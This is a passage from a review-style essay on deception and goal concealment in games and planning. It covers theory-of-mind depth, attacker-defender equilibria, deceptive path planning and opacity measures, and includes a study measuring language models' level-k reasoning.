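Theory of mind is reasoning about what someone else believes or wants. A deceiver uses first-order theory of mind to reason about what the observer thinks, and second-order to reason about what the observer thinks the deceiver thinks. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its agents to the second order, based on earlier findings that agents with first- and second-order theory of mind beat shallower opponents, while deeper reasoning adds little.

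*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses a model of a buyer and a seller to show one way the advantage can run out. The buyer enters a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, and so do the distances to them. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it, gaining its value minus the distance. The seller, who knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes, watches and then sets prices that also add up to 10. The buyer must then buy one fruit at the seller's price.

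The simplest buyer ignores the seller and takes whichever fruit is worth more after subtracting the distance. With these totals, it walks to the apple only if the apple's value is greater than its distance. A naive seller who sees the buyer walk eight steps for an apple infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and charges just under 8. This seller reasons like the naive observer on the grid.

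A deceptive buyer plans against the naive seller. Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. In a simplified version without random errors, walking honestly to the orange gains the buyer 0.5, but the seller sees this and charges about 9 for an orange, so buying one gains only another 0.5. If the buyer takes the apple instead, it loses 0.5. The seller then concludes only that the apple is worth more than 1 to the buyer, and prices both fruits at about 5. The buyer purchases an orange and gains 4.5, for a total of 4 instead of 1.

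The sceptical seller expects this trick. When the apple is so close that every deceptive buyer would take it, that choice reveals nothing, so the seller sets the prices as if it hadn't looked. It still pays attention when the buyer walks to the farther fruit, since a buyer would hardly do that without liking it.

Alon and colleagues found that a buyer who reasons still more deeply can barely turn this scepticism against the seller. This buyer manages only small ruses, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. Elsewhere it has to behave much like the deceptive buyer below it, because any other choice would lead the seller to overprice the fruit the buyer prefers. They conclude that the benefits of depth level off, at least in settings like this one. The computation required keeps growing, because the number of planning problems to solve increases exponentially with depth.

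### A partner simpler than expected

The sceptical seller does well because it faces the buyer it expects. If the buyer were honest, the seller would be ignoring good information. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) measures the losses from such a mistake in a simulated bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers part of a sum of money to a receiver. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

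A simple sender starts by offering nothing, offers more after a rejection and tries to offer less after an acceptance. A random sender ignores the receiver's answers. A basic receiver can usually tell from the first offer which of the two it faces. It rejects the simple sender's low offers until they improve, and accepts anything tolerable from the random sender, because rejecting wouldn't improve later offers.

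A scheming sender takes advantage of this. It first offers between 0.1 and 0.4 of the money, which a simple sender would never do, so the basic receiver decides the sender is random. The scheming sender then makes the smallest offers the receiver will accept. The receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender is as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other particular sequence.

A wary receiver that reasons one level above the schemer recognizes this tactic. It rejects low offers, posing as someone who demands more, and the schemer responds with better offers.

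The wary receiver assumes that every sender is either random or a schemer. Against a truly random sender, it takes an average of five rounds to accept that there is no plot, while the basic receiver takes two. It loses more against the simple sender, whose opening offer of nothing doesn't fit the schemer's pattern. The wary receiver therefore treats this sender as random and accepts low offers that it could have improved by rejecting them. It never discovers its error, because only a rejection would show that the sender responds.

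Here, reasoning one level above the simple sender earns more than reasoning three levels above it. On the grid, a deceiver two steps ahead of a level-1 observer also did worse than one a single step ahead.

Alon and colleagues suggest that this kind of overthinking may contribute to paranoia, but every player in their study was a program, and they tested no patients. They attribute the error to the assumption that the opponent always reasons exactly one level below the receiver. A receiver that allowed for several levels at once, as players do in the model of Camerer and colleagues, might avoid this error but would need more computation.

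An agent can also become suspicious without reasoning deeply. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives shallow agents a way to check whether an opponent's behaviour matches what their own models predict. If the mismatch is too large, the agent concludes that something is wrong, though it doesn't know what. It then stops relying on those models and acts defensively, for example by quitting the game even though this lowers its own reward. A deceiver that understands this check has to avoid triggering it, which limits how much it can take.

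The alarm reduced how much the deeper player exploited the shallower one, both in the bargaining game and in a zero-sum game where only one player knows which payoffs apply. An observer on the grid could use the same idea when a traveller supposedly heading for A walks through A and keeps going. The threshold is hard to set, because an oversensitive alarm will flag deception where there is none.

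### Language models and the depth of an opponent

In 2024, researchers were still using special prompts to make language models reason about opponents in steps. In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the other players' choices at one level and use those predictions at the next. In a version of the beauty contest, this raised its measured depth of reasoning from 0.25 to 1.89, about the same as that of readers of a financial newspaper.

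Measuring depth this way has two weaknesses. The beauty contest is probably in the models' training data, and in many games, including the one on the grid, different depths lead to the same action. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) introduces four games in which nearly every level up to 10 has its own action. Three are variants of known games. In the fourth, five players sit in a ring and pick numbers from 1 to 20, with bonuses for being exactly 3 below one neighbour or exactly 7 above the other. The answers for successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18 and 15, so a model that keeps subtracting 3 goes wrong after 11.

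The four models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, drawn with varying amounts of randomness. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models, using the least random histories.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past choices | Shown past choices, allowing an error of one level |
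|---|---|---|---|
| Modified money request | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% | 81–90.5% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |
| All-pay auction | 54–92.5% | 10–18% | 77.5–89.5% |
| Nash demand | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |

The low figures in the first column come from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Beyond level 4, it consistently played one level too low because it stopped reasoning too early, though each step was correct.

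Zhang and Sarkar also compared the depth a model stated in its reasoning with the depth of its action. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the two were almost identical at every depth. With the clearest histories, they differed only at depths 1 and 10. At depth 10, the models usually identified the opponent correctly but made the naive choice in 64 of 80 trials. With noisier histories, the stated depth and the depth of the action didn't match at any level. True agreement may be somewhat lower throughout, because the comparison leaves out trials whose reasoning or action matched no single level.

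An observer or deceiver rarely gets a description of its opponent's level, so the results from past choices matter more here. Those results look poor in two of the games, probably in large part because of the scoring. The correct answer is defined as the best response to an opponent who plays one level perfectly, but the histories come from opponents who often stray from their level.

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of 20. If the demands total more than 20, the player who demanded less gets 80 per cent of that demand and the other gets nothing. A perfect level-1 opponent demands 19, so 18 is scored as the correct answer. But even in the clearest histories, the opponent demands 19 only about 41 per cent of the time and usually demands less otherwise. Against this opponent, demanding 18 earns an average of 5.9, while demanding 15 earns 10.5. The scoring counts 15 as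 level 5, so a model that made this most profitable demand would look badly wrong.

In the all-pay auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins a prize of 12. The best reply to a level-1 opponent's history is to bid 3, one more than the marked answer of 2. This fits the jump in accuracy when Zhang and Sarkar allow an error of one level.

The models also seemed to overthink when the opponent had no strategy. At depth 1, where the history consists of random choices, they acted several levels deeper than the answer marked correct. In the auction, that answer is a bid of 1, which earns an average profit of about 0.6 against a random bidder. The most profitable bid is 10, which earns about 1.5, but the scoring counts it as ten levels deep.

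## What changes when both sides plan for each other?

A player that doesn't know how deeply its opponent reasons can look for a strategy that works at any depth. For the deceiver in the feint game, where each side made a single choice, tossing a coin was such a strategy. Rostobaya and colleagues look for such strategies in a 2025 Bayesian game that covers whole journeys on a map of any shape, with an observer that must act after every move.

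Their deceiver is an attacker heading for one of two goals, and their observer is a defender who places resources at them. Both know the map and how likely each goal is, but only the attacker knows which one is real. After each move, the defender gets one unit of resources for each unit of the attacker's travel time, puts them at one of the goals, and can't shift them later. The attacker tries to minimize the resources at its true goal when it arrives, and the defender tries to maximize them.

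Most earlier work scored deception by what the observer believed, but in this game a belief matters only through its effect on where the defender puts resources. As long as the attacker doesn't react to where the resources go, a defender that is 51 per cent sure of a goal should put everything there, just as it would at 99 per cent. Exaggeration can push a naive observer's probability for the true goal almost to zero, but that helps the attacker no more than pushing it just below one half. Detours also have a drawback, because every extra step gives the defender another unit of resources.

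If the defender knew the true goal, it would place everything there. The attacker would then take the shortest route, and its cost would equal the distance. An attacker that passes through the wrong goal and keeps going reveals its true goal, so the full remaining distance counts toward its cost.

### A defender that counts new progress

Finding an equilibrium by listing every possible journey won't work, since an attacker can wander for as long as it likes. Rostobaya and colleagues get around this by starting from a very simple defender. Call the likelier goal B and the other one A. (If they are equally likely, either can be B.) The defender remembers one number, the closest the attacker has come to B so far. After each move, it places its units at B with probability

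(previous closest distance − new closest distance) / length of the move

and otherwise places them at A. A move that heads straight for B from the closest point so far sends everything to B. A move that gets no closer to B than before sends everything to A.

Multiplying this probability by the length of the move gives the expected amount placed at B, which equals the drop in the closest distance. Over a complete journey to B, these drops add up to the distance from the start to B, so the expected total is that distance even if the attacker circles, doubles back or approaches A on the way. Passing through A doesn't lower the total either. The drops before A then fall short of the full distance by the closest distance reached, but the remaining trip from A to B is at least that long, and its full length counts toward the total.

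On the two-goal grid from the first section, suppose B is the true goal 60 per cent of the time. An attacker bound for B faces an expected 9 units on any route that avoids A. An attacker bound for A faces one unit for every step that brings it no closer to B. If it walks straight up the middle, each of the first six steps brings it closer to B, so the defender places six units at B. Only the last three steps, after the turn, add units at A, so the attacker faces 3.

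Moving further towards B makes things worse for this attacker. Each extra step right draws another unit to B, which does no harm, but the attacker must later step back left, which puts a unit at A. Each step of exaggeration therefore adds 1 to the cost. Going all the way through B before returning to A gives a cost of 6, the same as honestly turning left at the start.

Against this defender, the attacker's average loss is at least 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 units. Walking up the middle for both goals keeps the loss to exactly 6.6, and no defender can make an attacker who does this lose more. The path doesn't reveal the goal for the first six steps, so the defender can do no better than bet on B and be right 60 per cent of the time. That gives the defender 3.6 units on average, plus 3 after the turn. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium, and the attacker never needs to feint, unlike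 in the feint game, which left out the middle route.

The defender's rule doesn't model how the attacker plans. It involves no belief calculations or assumptions about efficiency, and it uses the prior only to decide which goal to call B.

### Using the likelier goal as cover

The middle path is convenient because it lies on a shortest route to each goal. Many maps have no such path, and on those the attacker has to randomize among routes.

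Suppose one road runs 4 miles from the start directly to B. Another runs 3 miles to a junction that is 1 mile from A and 3 miles from B. Both goals are 4 miles from the start, but the shortest routes to them separate immediately. B is again the true goal 60 per cent of the time, and the defender gets one unit per mile.

If every attacker took its shortest route, a defender that knew this would identify the goal at once and collect 4 units each time. If every attacker went by the junction, the defender would bet on B for the first 3 miles. It would collect 6 units from an attacker bound for B and 1 from an attacker bound for A, so the average would again be 4. The attacker does best if it takes the junction road on two-thirds of its trips to B and on all its trips to A. Trips to A and trips to B by that road then each make up 40 per cent of all trips, so a defender that sees an attacker on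 the junction road can't do better than guess, and the average it collects falls to 3.6 units.

The general strategy works in the same way. Rostobaya and colleagues first find the cheapest path to A against the defender that counts progress, and an attacker bound for A always follows it. An attacker bound for B starts along the same path and leaves it at one of two points. The earlier point is where the path stops heading straight for B, and the later one is where it makes its last new progress towards B. The attacker stays on until the later point with probability

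P(A) / P(B)

which makes the two goals equally likely, in the defender's eyes, between those points. If B has a prior of 0.9 instead of 0.6, this probability falls from two-thirds to one-ninth, but the paths themselves don't change.

Game theorists call the resulting pair of strategies a perfect Bayesian equilibrium because the defender's beliefs must also follow from the attacker's actual strategy by Bayes' rule.

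Deception benefits only the attacker bound for A, the less likely goal. The full distance from the start counts against the attacker bound for B whether or not it deceives, so it gains nothing by taking the longer road. Its detours only help disguise trips to A. A firm that plans both kinds of trip has good reason to use them, but a driver going to B who considers only today's trip does not.

### Equilibrium play against the older methods

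The first test used a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, again with priors of 0.6 and 0.4. In one comparison, Rostobaya and colleagues kept the attacker's equilibrium strategy but replaced the defender with a naive one, which forms its beliefs with the cost-difference rule and places each unit at the goal it considers likelier. The table shows the attacker's expected cost.

| Defender | True goal is the likelier one | True goal is the less likely one | Average |
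|---|---|---|---|
| Counts new progress | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Naive | 8.33 | 15 | 11 |

The averages are close, but the two defenders succeed on different trips. The naive defender completely catches an attacker bound for the less likely goal. When the attacker is bound for the likelier goal, the naive defender places 15 units there on the one-third of trips that go direct, but only 5 on the two-thirds that follow the deceptive path. It assumes that an attacker on that path is going where the path suggests, which is true half the time.

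While the two kinds of attacker share a path, the odds are even, so no defender can do better than being right half the time. The costs imply that the naive defender misplaces only one unit that matters, somewhere after the paths separate, on a branch the attacker uses 40 per cent of the time. This misplaced unit accounts for the whole difference of 0.4.

The second set of tests used 20-by-20 grids, with obstacles covering between 0 and 40 per cent of the squares and 200 random maps for each density. On both grid sizes, Rostobaya and colleagues also used Dragan and colleagues' older objectives to generate exaggerated and ambiguous attacker paths, which they ran against the defender that counts progress. On the smaller grid, both kinds of path did worse than the equilibrium path for the attacker heading to the less likely goal.

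They compared the results on the larger grids by value of information, the share of its cost that the attacker saves by keeping the goal secret:

value of information = (cost if the defender knew the goal − actual cost) / cost if the defender knew the goal

On the open two-goal grid this is (9 − 6.6)/9, or about 27 per cent. A value of zero means the secret is worthless.

Equilibrium play did best, followed by ambiguity and then exaggeration. With people who were seeing a deceptive robot for the first time, exaggeration did better than ambiguity. The new scoring, the new defender or both could explain the difference, but the comparison on the two-goal grid changes only the defender. The table shows the attacker's average cost when B is the true goal 60 per cent of the time. The naive defender uses b = 1.

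| Attacker's paths | Defender that counts progress | Naive defender |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: turn towards the goal, then up | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Ambiguous: up the middle, then turn | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Exaggerated: all the way through the decoy | 7.8 | 6.0 |

Exaggeration is the attacker's best strategy against the naive defender, but against the strategic defender it does worse than ambiguity and no better than honesty. In exchange for this protection, the strategic defender collects 1.2 units less than the naive one when the attacker is honest.

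In the 20-by-20 tests, the attacker's strategies produced different results only on trips to the less likely goal, which made up 40 per cent of the total, because the defender's rule fixes the outcome of the other trips. The defender also didn't know which kind of attacker it was facing. A defender that knew it was watching an exaggerator could have done more damage.

### Where the naive defender does just as well

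On the 20-by-20 maps without obstacles, the naive defender did exactly as well as the equilibrium defender because, as Rostobaya and colleagues explain, the two take the same actions there. On the open grid, for example, when an attacker walks up the middle, the naive defender's probabilities stay at 60 and 40, so it places six units at B and then follows the attacker's turn. The defender that counts progress does the same.

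But the naive defender and the defender that counts progress behave the same way only on the paths that the equilibrium attacker uses. Suppose an attacker bound for B takes one step left, six steps up and then four steps right. The step left makes the naive defender favour A by about five to one and keep placing units at A until the attacker is back on the middle column. The attacker's cost is 4 instead of 9. If attackers bound for A keep walking up the middle, at a cost of 3, the average cost falls from 6.6 to 3.6. Against the defender that counts progress, the sidestepping attacker's cost would still be 9.

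The naive defender did well in the tests because its opponent had prepared for a stronger defender. The same is true of the comparison of 11 with 11.4 on the smaller grid, which probably understates how much a naive defender can lose. The sidestep is also tuned to a fixed observer, but it neither helps nor hurts the attacker against the equilibrium defender, because an attacker bound for B incurs a penalty of 9 on any route that avoids A. The full exaggeration in the table does hurt the attacker against that defender.

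The same research group had already found that exaggeration fails on an open grid, in a game without probabilities. In *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023), a Mover walks to one of two piles of bananas while an Eater, who doesn't know which pile the Mover wants, eats one banana per step, either from a single pile or half from each. The Eater tries to do as well as possible in the worse of the two cases, so it never bets on the likelier goal.

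When a step brings the Mover closer to one pile and further from the other, the Eater eats from the pile it approached. When a step changes both distances equally, the Eater eats from whichever pile is on course to lose fewer bananas, or half from each if they are level. The Mover should therefore start with all the steps that favour neither pile. In one example, the Mover loses four bananas this way, five if it takes revealing steps too early, and six if it exaggerates. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that exaggeration can at best leave the Mover no worse off in this game, because each step towards the wrong pile saves at most one banana and adds a later revealing step that always loses one.

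On the two-goal grid, the Eater would take 6 units from the true goal, whether that was A or B. The Bayesian defender takes 9 units when the goal is B and 3 when it is A, so it averages 6.6 if B has a 60 per cent prior. It does worse than the Eater on trips to A but better on average.

### When deception isn't worth trying

In some positions the attacker's best plan is to go straight to its goal. Rostobaya and colleagues give an example in their 2025 game with priors of 0.7 and 0.3, where the secret has no value. The two-goal grid has a similar position at (0, 6), halfway between A and B, where every step towards one goal leads away from the other. If an attacker bound for A first walks towards B, it has to come back, and the defender places a unit at A for every step of the return and the rest of the trip. An attacker bound for B loses 3 from there on any route that avoids A, so a detour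 gains it nothing.

The attacker gains much more from hiding its goal when the less likely goal, A, lies on the way to the more likely one, B. Every step towards A is then also a step towards B, so the defender leaves A undefended until the attacker arrives.

Obstacles can create either situation. On the 20-by-20 maps, the average value of information fell as obstacles became denser, but it varied more from map to map. Some obstacles let the paths to the two goals overlap for longer, while others forced them to separate early. A planner that always tries to deceive will therefore waste steps on some maps, whereas the equilibrium attacker deceives only where it helps.

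### Deceiving with resources instead of movement

The 2025 method handles only two goals and one secret. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) allows more than two goals and gives the secret to the defender. The defender knows which of several assets is real and reinforces one asset at each step. The attacker moves across the map, sees where the resources go and must work out which asset to attack.

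Calculating an equilibrium is difficult because the attacker's beliefs depend on the defender's strategy, which in turn depends on how those beliefs will change. Pan and colleagues treat the joint probability of each secret and each sequence of events as a single unknown, so they don't have to multiply beliefs by strategies. This turns the task into a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The program can still grow exponentially with the length of the game, and the published test uses a 4-by-4 grid with two assets.

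In that test, asset 0 is the real one 20 per cent of the time and asset 1 is the real one 80 per cent of the time. The defender earns 1 point for each unit it places at the real asset before the attacker reaches either asset, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one. Its expected score is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the attacker knew which asset was real, so the value of information is 19 per cent of the expected loss against an informed attacker.

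The defender achieves this by wasting some resources on the decoy. It makes its first placement there 29 per cent of the time when asset 0 is real and 16 per cent of the time when asset 1 is real. An attacker that sees the first unit go to asset 0 raises its probability that asset 0 is real from 20 to 53 per cent. With that belief, attacking either asset has the same expected result at a later fork in the attacker's route. Pan and colleagues contrast this with "deception for the sake of deception", in which a planner maximizes a separate deception score even when doing so hurts its real objective.

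Their checks also show that a strategy can tie against an equilibrium player and still be exploitable. An attacker that always goes to the likelier asset does exactly as well against the equilibrium defender as the equilibrium attacker does. But a defender that expected this could improve its score to −16 by reinforcing the real asset every time. A defender that always reinforces the real asset also ties against the equilibrium attacker, but an attacker that knew this habit could identify the real asset from the first placement, and the defender's score would fall to −20.6.

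### When both sides have a secret

*Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) studies a traveller that hides its destination from an opponent that can make roads harder to travel. The opponent hides which roads it can affect, so each side has to guess the other's secret while protecting its own.

In the first version of the game, only the opponent has a secret, and the traveller starts out 80 per cent sure which of two types it faces. Both types make the same first change to the roads, although one of them could do more immediate harm with a different change. The traveller therefore learns nothing and stays 80 per cent sure. It then chooses a safe route with an expected cost of 17, because the alternative has an expected cost of 45.8. In the 2025 game, the attacker's mixing brought the defender's belief to one half, but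 here the opponent does best by leaving the belief unchanged, so a good deceiver doesn't always try to make the possibilities equally likely.

The traveller's expected cost is 18.76 if neither side has a secret, 14.7 if only the traveller has one, 20.3 if only the opponent has one, and 18.41 if both do. The traveller's secret cuts this cost by 22 per cent when the opponent has none, but by only 9 per cent when the opponent has one too. The opponent's secret raises the traveller's cost by 8 per cent when the traveller has none, and by 25 per cent when the traveller also has one.

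Rostobaya and colleagues prove that when both sides have secrets, one side's secret can become more valuable only if the other's becomes less valuable. The proof relies only on how the four costs are divided by one another, so it would work for any four positive numbers and is less informative than it sounds. Comparing strategies gives a better picture of the traveller's loss. When only the traveller has a secret, its best deceptive strategy saves 4.06 compared with the strategy it would use with nothing to hide. The strategy it uses when both sides have secrets saves only 0.32 in that same setting, because it gives up much of its own deception to guard against the opponent's.

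## Which deception survives an observer who knows the method?

On the open two-goal grid, the equilibrium attacker from the last section could publish its strategy without doing any worse, because its first six steps are the same for both goals. Varying the route, as DeMP does, only slows down an observer that learns, whereas a shared route leaves the observer nothing to learn except how often the deceiver goes to each goal.

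A path can look ambiguous to a naive observer even if the planner would produce a different path for another goal. The ambiguous planner of Fang and colleagues steers the agent to the line of points equally far from the true goal and a false one, and then along it. At each step it balances staying equally far from both goals against progress towards the true one, which can make the agent drift slightly towards the true goal. A naive observer would hardly react to this drift, but an observer who reran the planner for the other goal might get a path that drifted the other way.

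### Planning for every destination at once

Bernardini and colleagues avoid this problem by planning the paths to all destinations together. In their model, a strategy is a set of paths, P, with at least one path to each destination. To reach a destination, the deceiver picks at random among the paths in P that lead there, and the observer may know the whole set.

They measure concealment by the disclosing distance, which is how far the deceiver still has to go when its destination becomes certain to an observer who knows the set. The set as a whole gets the score of its worst path:

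λ(P) = largest disclosing distance of any path in P

They treat cost in the same way:

C(P) = largest value of (length of path / shortest distance to its destination) in P

A planner can then look for the lowest-cost set that keeps λ below a chosen threshold, or for the set with the lowest λ within a given budget.

On the two-goal grid, the best set has two paths. Both go up the middle to (0, 6), where one turns left to A and the other right to B. The observer becomes certain of the goal after the first step of the turn, when two steps remain. The table compares this set with the paths from two other planners, assuming the observer knows which planner the deceiver uses.

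| Planner | Steps per trip | Steps left when the goal becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: turn towards the goal, then up | 9 | 8 |
| Exaggerated: all the way through the decoy | 15 | 14 |
| Shared: up the middle, then turn | 9 | 2 |

The shared path takes no extra steps. The deceiver gives up only its choice of route, because just one of the 84 shortest routes to B passes through (0, 6).

### Pairs, triples and a limit no budget can beat

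Bernardini and colleagues build shared paths like the one on the grid for any two destinations that lie close together. The two paths stay together until they are near both destinations and then split, so each destination serves as a decoy for the other.

An isolated destination has no such neighbour, so the method uses three paths. All three pass close to the isolated destination, where one turns off to it. The other two continue together towards a pair of neighbouring destinations and split only when they are near both.

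Suppose the grid has a third goal, D, at (9, 0). It is nine steps from the start, like A and B, but 12 steps from B and 18 from A. To protect all three goals, some travellers to A and B have to walk right, to (6, 0), first. From there, a traveller to D goes straight on and becomes identifiable with two steps left. The others cross to (0, 6) and split as before, reaching their goals in 21 steps instead of nine. The set also keeps the two direct paths up the middle, so a traveller to A or B takes the 21-step path half the time.

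If all three goals are equally likely, half the agents that reach (6, 0) are going to D, so an observer who knows the set can infer only a 50 per cent chance of D. A naive observer with b = 1 would be more than 99 per cent sure of D at that point, and wrong half the time. The agents going to A and B do all the extra walking, although the detour protects only trips to D.

No path, however long, can reduce the disclosing distance below 2 on this map. Each path needs a companion path that leads to a different destination and stays with it until it is nearly there, and that companion needs a companion too. Bernardini and colleagues prove that following this chain always leads to two paths that are each other's companions. Those two must split close to both their destinations, so the distance between the two closest destinations sets the limit. On an open grid where the closest two are n steps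 apart, the limit is n/2, rounded up, minus 1. A and B, the closest pair here, are six steps apart, so the limit is 2.

The limit doesn't depend on how isolated the true goal is. If any two destinations on the map are close together, the deceiver can use them to hide a trip to a third one far away, provided it can make the detours needed.

The earlier ten-by-ten example, where joint planning protected a destination for four steps and separate planning for none, has the same structure. Two of its four destinations are close together, and the joint plan protects the other two with triples. Separate planning failed because the paths to one of these isolated destinations began differently from every path to the other destinations.

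### What the detours cost

Relaxing the threshold shortens the paths unevenly. With the third goal at D, the longest path in the optimal set takes 21 steps when the disclosing distance is capped at 2, 19 at 3, and 17 at 4. At 5 it drops to 9, because B and D can now serve as decoys for each other. A traveller who walks right to (3, 0) is on a shortest route to both, so no one needs a detour.

Bernardini and colleagues also found sudden drops in their experiments and explain them the same way, as happening because splitting points that require shorter paths come within the threshold. Under the tightest protection, the longest path was roughly five times the shortest route on one 100-by-100 grid with eight destinations, and more than three times on a map of Shanghai with 12 destinations. These figures are for the longest path in each set, so they overstate the extra distance of an average trip.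 In the example with D, the longest path is 2.3 times the shortest route, but the average over all trips is 13 steps, or 1.4 times.

The computation is manageable because the algorithm only has to consider pairs and triples. The proof shows that no other kind of set can do better. The algorithm took less than four minutes on average on 200 by 200 grids with 12 destinations.

### Certain and nearly certain

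Disclosing distance registers only certainty, so it misses cases where the observer is almost certain. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025) criticize a similar all-or-nothing standard used in control engineering in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, two behaviours produce the same observations, but the one involving the secret occurs 99 per cent of the time and the other 1 per cent. The system passes the test because the observer can't be certain, even though guessing that the secret was involved would be right 99 times in 100.

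The same thing can happen at (6, 0). If a share r of the travellers to A and B take the detour and the three goals are equally likely, the informed observer's probability for D is 1/(1 + 2r).

| Share of A and B trips that detour | Average length of those trips | Probability of D at (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 10.2 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 15 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 21 | 0.33 |

The disclosing distance is 2 in every row. A firm that judged its plan by that number alone could nearly eliminate the detours and keep a perfect score while revealing D. The random choice that Bernardini and colleagues prescribe corresponds to the 50 per cent row. Unequal priors weaken the deception in a similar way, because even a fully shared path leaves them unchanged.

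Shi and colleagues instead measure the observer's remaining uncertainty as conditional entropy:

H(secret | observations) = −Σ P(secret, observations) · log₂ P(secret | observations)

One method is to assume an observer who knows the agent's policy exactly, and search for the policy that maximizes the observer's uncertainty about the secret, measured as entropy, while still earning a required reward. For a yes-or-no secret, the entropy is 1 bit when the observer finds both answers equally likely and 0 when it is always certain.

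In one test, an agent moved for 12 steps among five sensors, each of which missed it 30 per cent of the time. The secret was whether it ended in one of several marked cells. The best policy found left the observer with 0.888 bits of uncertainty, about as much as if the observer were always 69 per cent sure of one answer. Policies that earned more reward generally hid less, because to hide the secret the agent spent time wandering in and out of sensor range that it could have spent at its goal.

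### When the secret is a stop on the way

An observer who sees the whole path always learns the destination. Takahashi and Fukunaga (2024), in *On the Transit Obfuscation Problem*, point out that a place the agent visits or inspects along the way, such as a depot, can still stay secret. Their observer can carry out a replay attack, rerunning the planner on each possible stop to see which ones produce the observed path. The planner therefore groups the possible stops and returns the same path for every stop in a group. Because that path covers the whole group, the observer can watch the entire trip without learning which of those stops was the real one.

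They also require the stops in a group to be a minimum distance apart, because an enemy could easily guard several adjacent places. Larger groups and wider spacing both made the paths longer. On video game maps, with at least two stops in each group, the best planner's paths were about 20 per cent longer than the shortest path past the real stop. Pairing the stops at random produced paths that were 43 to 71 per cent longer.

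### Hiding behind weak sensors

A deceiver can also keep its destination secret to the end if the observer can't see everything. The k-ambiguous plans in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* rely on this limited view to leave at least k goals possible. The observer receives a signal after each action and keeps a list of all the situations that fit the signals so far.

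In the main example, an enemy knows what cargo a port holds at the start. Its informants then report that a crate was loaded onto a ship, but not which crate, and that new cargo arrived, but not what it was. The enemy can work out which crate left if the port loads a sensitive crate before taking in the new cargo, but not if the new cargo arrives first. Both plans contain the same actions, so the port can hide which crate left just by changing their order.

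The planner was tested on three standard sets of planning problems, each problem with five candidate goals. The observer saw only the type of each action, such as "pick up", and the planner had to leave at least three goals possible. The table gives the average number of actions, along with the results for a version that instead narrows the possible goals to at most two.

| Problems | Shortest plan | At least three goals possible | At most two goals possible |
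|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Delivering packages | 23.7 | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| Drivers and trucks | 11.2 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

The plans that hide the goal are 21 to 28 per cent longer than the shortest plans, and the plans that reveal it are nearly as long as those that hide it. Much of the extra length therefore probably comes from the search method, which doesn't guarantee the shortest plan of either kind, rather than from hiding the goal. Finding the plans that hide the goal took between 25 and 200 times as long as finding the shortest ones.

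The guarantee that an observer with the planner's code has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the true goal assumes that the deceiver has described the observer's sensors correctly. If one informant at the port can read the labels on the crates, the number of possible goals falls to one, and the port's operators get no warning.

Keren and colleagues prove that more precise sensors can never lengthen the time an agent can hide its goal, and can greatly shorten it. On package-delivery problems, an agent that kept to optimal plans could hide its goal for an average of 13 steps from an observer who saw only the type of each action, but for only 1 step from an observer who saw every action in full. The effect was small on grids, where merging cells into blocks of four lengthened concealment by about 10 per cent. Keren and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately make an observer's information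 less precise, for example by turning off their phone's GPS so that the observer knows only which mobile phone cell they are in.

A single camera in the wrong place can have the same effect. On one route in a small road network from Bernardini and colleagues, the observer cannot see the first two junctions and becomes certain of the destination only when the traveller is one step away. With cameras at every junction, the observer knows the destination after the first step, with three steps left. The shared path on the two-goal grid avoids this problem because it is planned for an observer who sees every step.

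Staying out of sight can also reveal the agent's goal to an observer who knows the method. The planner of Yammanuru and colleagues can penalize routes through an enemy's field of view, so the agent goes around it. If the planner does this only on trips to B, failing to see the agent is evidence that it is heading to B.

Whether a goal is hidden depends on the observer. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) uses this by searching for a single plan that leaves an enemy with at least k possible goals but leaves a friend, who has different sensors, with at most j.

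### Giving up the false belief

Agents often have less freedom to choose their route than the deceiver on the open grid. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2026) studies an agent that must stay within a set distance of a planned path. The observer in this study still expects honest movement, so the method may not work against an observer who knows it, but the conflict the paper describes is general. The more closely the agent follows an efficient path, the faster it reveals where the path leads.

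Wang and colleagues' controller blends a movement that hides the goal with one that follows the path. It can do both if the permitted distance isn't too small, though they haven't proved that hiding is impossible at smaller distances. Their guarantee is also probabilistic and weakens over time. If each step keeps the goal hidden with 99 per cent probability, the guarantee for 50 steps is only about 60 per cent.

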